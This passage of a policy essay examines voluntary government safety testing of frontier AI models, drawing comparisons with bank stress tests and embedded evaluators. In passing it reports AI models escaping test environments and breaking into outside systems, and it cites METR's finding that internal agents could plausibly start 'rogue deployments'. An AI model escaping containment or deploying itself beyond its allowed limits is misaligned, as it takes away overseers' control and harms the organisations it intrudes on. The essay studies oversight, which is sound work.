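The two accounts from September 2025 are also the best evidence that developers work hard on government tests. OpenAI's teams met the British institute's teams about once a week from May until August 2025, and OpenAI built special configurations of its systems in response to the testers' findings. Anthropic communicated daily during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions. Both companies assigned busy, expensive engineers to a voluntary programme with no pass mark.

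This is fairly strong evidence against the view that firms do almost nothing when there are no formal consequences, but it doesn't refute the milder claim that they do less. Both companies were getting free work from specialists in return, including people with national security expertise whom they could not easily hire. A developer would want to know how its safeguards can be broken much more than it would want an official estimate of how dangerous its model is, so its effort on safeguard testing may not carry over to other tests.

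Documents mattered as well as meetings. Anthropic found that internal material helped testers concentrate on the most promising areas "rather than searching blindly". A developer can therefore affect how much a test achieves by choosing how much to explain, even if it supplies exactly the model the testers asked for.

#### How long testers had

The time developers allow for testing is easier to measure than their helpfulness, but the published figures are patchy. The British institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, roughly two months before ChatGPT Agent came out in July and three months before GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI describes this testing as continuing work not tied to a single launch. It covered only one kind of misuse, and a developer might allow much less time for testing others.

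NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that the joint American and British test of the model in 2024 took place in "a limited period of pre-deployment access". The announcement in which NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by CAISI gives no duration for any of them. The total is therefore little help in judging effort, since forty two-day evaluations would involve far less work than forty lasting two months each.

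A fixed period of access also reveals less as safeguards improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. If the easier model took one expert two hours, the harder one would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. A team with only one week might find nothing, and the developer could then advertise a clean result that was mostly due to the short testing time. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a test that finds none may have been too short.

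A short test is not always the developer's fault, because the institutes have limited staff. A developer that offers two months may get testers for only two weeks. Launch dates also encourage haste. METR and similar organisations argue, according to Arnold and Llerena, that regular reports not tied to releases would remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. OpenAI similarly wrote, from its own experience, that ongoing work can be more productive than one-off tests before release.

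#### Which version they tested

The British institute tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, reported what it found, and then tested the strengthened versions. Anthropic also supplied several early versions of its filters and kept providing newer ones after release. Such repeated testing is the most convincing evidence of effort, since it addresses the worry that a developer will submit one version and sell another. It also takes the most time from the developer's engineers.

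CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it ran its attacks on the version OpenAI had already released. Testers therefore clearly had the same product as customers. The drawback was that customers were already using it when CAISI found a way to take over their sessions.

Neither arrangement helps much with models that a developer never plans to sell. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. A test prompted by an upcoming launch would not have covered it. CAISI has evaluated some models that remain unreleased, so fewer such models may go untested than this case suggests, but Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use the most capable models only internally.

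#### A model that one institute did not get

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model went only to approved organisations, with looser safeguards than usual.

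Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and added that the British institute had more capacity overall than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth". The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so developers in general had not abandoned it.

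The case is weak evidence for the claim about effort, because Anthropic did submit the model to testing in the United States. It is stronger evidence about voluntary participation. Anthropic had written warmly about its daily contact with British testers, but it could leave them out a year later, and no rule required it to explain why.

#### How hard developers looked at their own records

Developers' searches of their own records are the most direct evidence of how much effort they put into finding weaknesses. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, all within a day of starting the review. The earliest dated from April, so the company had held records of its models breaking into other organisations for about three months without anyone at the company knowing. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more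 thoroughly.

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement had made such incidents a public scandal. This timing fits the effort claim, since the company looked harder once the stakes had risen sharply. But Anthropic also learned from the announcement what to look for. Its staff had believed that the test environment had no internet connection, so they had little reason to search for models that had used one. Because the new pressure and the new information arrived on the same day, the timing can't show which of them prompted the search, and the episode gives the effort claim moderate support at most.

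OpenAI took longer and had far more to read. In mid-October it disclosed four incidents, all of which had happened in June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In the hospital data case, an automated grader checked the agent's work but did not consistently flag the problem, and marked some of the responses as correct. This suggests that part of the delay came from inadequate tools, a problem that more staff time alone might not have fixed.

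There is no good evidence that any developer deliberately avoided looking for problems, but the incentive to do so is plain. OpenAI searched its records and drew a series of headlines about rogue agents, while a competitor that never searched had nothing to announce. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in badly drafted laws. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company does best to assess very little.

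### Scores of voluntary conduct

The 2025 study of the White House commitments turned the eight pledges into a detailed rubric and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain their models, averaging 17%.

A low score on that commitment is hard to interpret, because a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it and would score much like a company with none. OpenAI's high score is no easier to interpret. A year later, the company was explaining why it had not mentioned the wiki. The study could not have anticipated this, but it shows that a company's record of publishing documents may be a poor guide to how it handles an embarrassing incident.

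*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models and how people use them. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Some of the fall reflects changes to the index, which added new indicators and companies in 2025, so the lower average does not mean that every developer became more secretive.

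Businesses that sell mainly to other firms, such as IBM, were consistently more open than those that sell to the public. Five large developers that belong to the same industry body, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. The index's explanation is that they share a reason to avoid a low score but have little reason to achieve a high one. This supports the effort claim reasonably well, because it suggests that companies work on transparency as much as they are rewarded for it. Corporate customers may well ask for documentation before signing a contract, which members of the public rarely do.

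Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into being assessed. A developer could raise its score by assigning two people to complete the forms, without being more open about its engineers' concerns.

According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Although the finding is about promises rather than tests, it is relevant to a government that relies on a developer's promise to keep submitting its models.

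None of these scores measures what developers tell governments in private, so they are decent evidence of public openness but poor evidence of candour in government testing. Anthropic's list of known vulnerabilities, for example, would not raise its score on an index of public documents. A developer could also score well by publishing an excellent report on each new model while ignoring CAISI's emails.

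### Who writes the record

Most public information about this cooperation comes from its participants. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe in September 2025. The British institute's four-paragraph confirmation refers readers to the companies' websites for the details, as does NIST (2025). Both statements may be entirely accurate. But the two institutes depend on developers for access to future models, and an official who complained in public that a developer had sent an outdated version might not receive another. Readers would therefore hear about successful collaborations whether or not the developers had cooperated fully.

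Outsiders' accounts, by contrast, tend to be unfavourable. Hugging Face caught an intruder, researchers came across the wiki, and an Australian senator asked for the Medicare emails. Outsiders are unlikely to come across a productive weekly meeting between OpenAI and the British institute, or to ask for records of it. The public record therefore combines favourable stories that the participants selected with unfavourable ones that outsiders uncovered, and contains very little about routine cases. The Medicare emails are unusually valuable because they show dates and wording that neither a developer nor an evaluator chose to publish.

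The largest gap in openness is some developers' silence about incidents. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped a test environment. Meta soon disclosed a case too. Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers had reported nothing similar, but KQED warns that this does not mean nothing had happened.

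Counting published incidents can even make the more thorough developer look worse. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. The first reads nearly all its records, finds 18 incidents and publishes 15. The second barely looks, finds 2 and publishes both. The second has been fully candid about what it knows and the first has withheld three incidents, but the public has learned much more from the first. Many people will still conclude that the first developer's models are more than seven times as dangerous.

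California may provide some information that developers did not select. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the critical safety incidents reported to it by large developers and the public, according to CalMatters (2025). The public cannot obtain the underlying incident reports through records requests, and the versions legislators see may omit trade secrets. The state's report could also be very short, since even the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify as a critical safety incident.

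## Judging the effort and not the result

A supervisor that wants both candour and effort could ignore how bad a bank's results are and attach consequences to the quality of its work. The earlier model left no room for this, because one number, *s*, stood for all the stakes. Let *s* now stand only for the stakes on the result, and let *t*, also between 0 and 1, stand for the stakes on effort, such as a reprimand for a careless submission. Candour still falls as *s* rises, but effort now depends on *t*:

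useful information = (1 − *s*)(*b* + *rt*)

If the supervisor sets *s* at 0 and *t* at 1, both banks find and report all of their weaknesses (0.2 + 0.8 for the reluctant bank and 0.8 + 0.2 for the willing one). With a single set of stakes, the supervisor could learn of at most 0.3125 of the reluctant bank's weaknesses and 0.8 of the willing bank's, and it could not reach both maximums in the same exercise.

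The ECB's ordinary stress tests roughly separate the consequences of effort from those of results. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019) explains that the quality and punctuality of a bank's submission feed into its Pillar 2 requirement, which is binding, while its projected losses feed into its Pillar 2 guidance, which is only a recommended cushion. A bank that submits careless work can therefore face a higher binding requirement.

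### Whether a supervisor can see effort

The perfect score of 1.0 assumes that the supervisor can observe effort separately from the result. In practice, an examiner who sees a large loss may go through the calculation more suspiciously and mark it down. Let λ be the share of the stakes on effort that ends up falling on bad results, so that *s* = λ*t*:

useful information = (1 − λ*t*)(*b* + *rt*)

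With *t* at 1, the supervisor learns 1 − λ from either bank. For the reluctant bank, this is more than the supervisor would learn from an exercise with no stakes if λ is below 0.8. For the willing bank, λ must be below 0.2, because the supervisor already learns a lot from it without stakes. If λ is 1, the supervisor punishes bad results as heavily as bad work, and the formula becomes the earlier one.

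Examiners can also make the opposite mistake of taking large losses as proof of hard work, which lets a bank earn a good mark by exaggerating them.

The assumption fails most seriously when a firm pretends it cannot do what is asked. Suppose ten banks submit no estimate of their flood losses and say they lack the data. Seven are telling the truth, and three have bought a flood map and disliked what it showed. If the supervisor excuses missing data to avoid punishing the seven, it also lets the three off. Invoices from map suppliers might expose the three, but a bank that expects such a check can choose not to buy the map. The supervisor can reduce the problem by accepting the excuse only once. A bank that could not get the data this year can start collecting it, so the same gap two years later is a fair reason for a poor mark.

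### Ways to secure good work

The simplest method is a minimum standard for submissions. A supervisor could require the addresses of large borrowers' main buildings, a cross-check with a second model, and the name of the senior person who approved the figures. Whether a bank has complied does not depend on how large its losses are. But a bank can supply everything on the list without much thought, and whoever writes the list must know what good work looks like.

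That knowledge is thin in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could check. Officials could still set standards for recording details such as which tests a developer ran, and on which version of the model, before anyone agrees on the best tests.

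Supervisors can also send poor work back. A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows that a reader can fault the work while accepting the result. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR asked for a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

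METR could separate the two questions partly because it had other evidence about the model, including its own tests. Without such evidence, a supervisor would find it harder to tell a sound conclusion from a lucky one. Returning work also takes staff time on both sides. And if a supervisor returns only low estimates, a bank may simply raise its figure until the supervisor accepts it.

Comparing firms with their peers is the best way to counter feigned inability. A bank can hardly claim that its borrowers' addresses were impossible to find when similar banks have found 90% of theirs. The method fails if every bank does equally poor work or buys the same faulty model. There are few frontier developers to compare, but an assessor can examine several together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one process for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

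A supervisor can use its own estimates to decide which figures to question. The ECB does this with its own models, but these often use less detailed data than the banks have. If banks learn what the supervisor's model predicts, they may submit similar figures to avoid questions, and the supervisor then doesn't get the private information it was asking for. It would do better to withhold its estimates until the banks have submitted theirs.

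Another method is to protect only what a firm discloses in good faith and on time, as the aviation schemes do. A bank that reports a weakness by the deadline would face no penalty for it, while one that knew of the weakness and left it out would lose the protection. This gives the bank a reason to report weaknesses, which a blanket promise does not. But good faith is a judgement about motives, and a bank that fears officials will later decide it acted in bad faith gains little from the offer. A test based on the bank's records would be more predictable, but only if the supervisor also requires the bank to keep them.

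Finally, a supervisor can announce a date from which poor work will have consequences. If that date is in 2030 and a bank needs two years to collect its borrowers' addresses, it has to start by 2028. The announcement gets work done in advance, which no check on a finished submission can do. But if the supervisor announces that results will count too, the ratchet effect returns and the bank has a reason to look safe from the start, so only the quality of the work should count.

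### What close questioning did to banks

The ECB combines several of these methods in its ordinary tests. Its staff ask three rounds of questions, as in the climate test, and "flag" any bank projection that differs materially from the ECB's own models or from other banks' figures. The bank must then "comply or explain", which means accepting the supervisor's view or supplying evidence for its own.

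In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021) used confidential records of the 2016 test to study whether this questioning changed how much risk banks took. They measured risk by risk-weight density, the average risk weight on a bank's loans and other credit exposures. If £100 million of lending counts as £40 million when the bank calculates its capital, the density is 40%.

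The 2019 article compared 63 banks that took part in the test with 69 smaller ones that did not, before and after 2016. The tested banks' density fell by about 4.2 percentage points relative to the others. Among the tested banks, those with more flags than the median reduced their density by 5.6 points more than the rest. Density fell by a further 2.5 points at banks with flags still open in a third round. The amount of capital at issue in the flags made no detectable difference, so banks seem to have responded to how much the ECB questioned them.

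The ECB chose which banks to test largely by size, not at random. Kok and colleagues found that risk had moved in parallel in the two groups beforehand, and that the result held when they compared banks of similar size. It also held for lending whose risk weights come from standard formulas, so it was not only due to banks using models that made their risk look lower. The flags were not random either, because banks with weak risk management may have received more of them and also had more room to improve, although flagged banks had not been riskier at the outset.

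Kok and colleagues found no evidence that higher capital requirements or the publication of results explained the fall. That fits the idea that a supervisor can influence banks without punishing bad results. However, American studies find that capital requirements have a strong effect. Kok and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because the European test was not pass or fail.

This is good evidence that scrutiny changes how banks behave, but less direct evidence that it improves submissions. Results still influenced capital guidance in 2016, and a bank can take less risk without being more candid. Banks also evidently gamed the exercise while under close questioning. The 2019 article repeated Niepmann and Stebunovs's analysis on 85 banks and found the same pattern of convenient model changes, even after including the figures that banks had submitted before the ECB corrected them.

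### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI developers have recently let outsiders observe their work from the inside, which makes effort easier to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and likened the team to resident bank examiners. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

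| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data and records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and documents |
| Redaction by the developer | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
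| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about internal-only models |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) give the Anthropic terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length and scope of Apollo's work, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the publishing terms.

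OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can have much the same effect as a veto if the developer has replaced the model by the time the report appears.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and says that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

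The rule about employees may matter more for candour than the missing messages. A manager at a bank may block bad news from an analyst, and OpenAI could similarly block an engineer's remark if the company has to confirm it before Apollo can publish it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Redaction was a serious limit even at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, mostly using access that predated the October announcement. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers at least know how much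 they are taking on trust.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic was therefore franker with an evaluator that could not punish it than with the public, as the candour claim predicts. But it may also have wanted to hide its progress from competitors, which would explain the difference without any fear of punishment.

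Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The objection about authority is strong if METR's job is to restrain Anthropic. If its job is to find out what Anthropic knows, a lack of authority may help, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement when METR's questions became unwelcome.

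### What a government could copy

Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. CAISI could do the same with every developer. Such a record attaches a stake to how well a developer cooperates but not to how dangerous its model is, so it comes close to raising *t* while leaving *s* at zero. CAISI could also adopt Apollo's rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and METR's right to disclose when redactions matter.

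Copying other terms would be a mistake. OpenAI chose its assessors and must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, although Transluce accepts no payment. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors, assign them to developers neutrally and pay for the system through an opt-in industry fee. Neutral assignment would remove that reason for leniency, but a developer might disclose less to an auditor it had not chosen.

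Here is how a voluntary test on these lines could work (the design and numbers are invented). A developer gives CAISI the version it intends to release, both with and without safeguards, for 20 working days. It also hands over four things:

- records of every test of dangerous abilities it has run on the model, including abandoned ones
- the prompts and tools that produced its best results
- the vulnerabilities it knows of
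- a list of changes since the last version CAISI saw

If the login fails for three days, CAISI extends the test by three days, so the developer gains nothing by stalling. If the developer launches the model before the test ends, CAISI announces that the test was incomplete. Officials promise not to use a dangerous finding to delay the model, refuse a contract or impose a fine.

CAISI marks the submission by comparing the developer's best result with its own. Suppose one developer reports that its model completes a simulated break-in on 60% of attempts and CAISI reaches 62%, while another reports 5% and CAISI reaches 35%. The first developer has the more dangerous model but earns the better mark, because it reported almost all of the capability CAISI found. The second either searched badly or kept something back, and CAISI can mark its submission as poor without establishing which.

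This works only if CAISI's testers are good enough. If they also get only 5% out of the model, the second developer gets full marks for feigned inability. CAISI could partly correct this by revising the mark if outside researchers got 35% after the model's release.

The government also cannot make a bad mark very costly while the test remains voluntary. A developer that values taking part at $5 million and sees a 20% chance of an undeserved bad mark will decline if the mark would cost it more than $25 million. Officials could offer more in return, for example by buying only from developers that complete the test, whatever the result.

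### A finding too grave to ignore

Suppose CAISI finds on the twelfth day that the model could shut down a regional power grid, and that a competent amateur could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. No government would keep its promise of no consequences then, just as none would for a bank close to failure, so *s* is above zero for the most serious findings.

Less dramatic findings can also put pressure on a government. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had no power to act on this, but less than two weeks later NPR reported that METR's work on AI-driven research had raised concern and that some people in the field wanted new regulation.

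Those who put candour first would define the exception narrowly and in advance. The government would reserve the right to hold back a model that met a published definition of grave danger, but would promise not to fine the developer or use its disclosures in court. Aviation authorities do something similar when they change a dangerous procedure without punishing the pilot who reported it. However, this promise would not protect the developer from the delay, which may harm it more than anything else.

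Those who prioritise effort reply that no promise can cover the most serious findings, so they would make testing compulsory and rely on the government's own testers. But a law can much more easily compel a developer to hand over a model and its documents than make an engineer mention an unrecorded trick that doubles the model's success rate.

Suppose a developer knows its model has a dangerous capability, and holding the model back would cost $200 million. If the developer says nothing, CAISI has a 50% chance of finding the capability anyway. If CAISI misses it, there is a 10% chance that officials discover it after launch and cut off customers, which would cost the developer $500 million. Silence costs $125 million on average (0.5 × $200 million + 0.5 × 0.1 × $500 million), which is less than the $200 million the developer would lose by disclosing the capability, so it stays silent.

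If officials were 60% likely to discover the ability after launch, silence would cost $250 million and the developer would report it without an incentive. The hard cases are therefore abilities that outsiders would be slow to notice. For these, the government could offer a shorter delay to developers that come forward, which is reasonable because their engineers can start on a repair at once. If that cut the cost of reporting to $100 million, the developer would do better to report. Better testers would also help, but with these numbers they would not be enough on their own, because even if they were certain to find the ability, silence would cost no more than reporting. The effort side is right that a promise cannot cover the gravest findings, but the lenient treatment that the candour side prefers could still encourage developers to report them.

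A serious finding could also go to the developer's board before the government. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony that this committee has twice formally asked for a model to be held back. An evaluator might give such a committee ten days to act before telling officials, so that the company could fix the model first. However, the campaign doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the company independently enough, and cites the events around the Hugging Face breach.

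Ten days could also be too long if employees already use the model. In its report on early 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not to make them highly robust. Postponing a public release would not reduce this danger.
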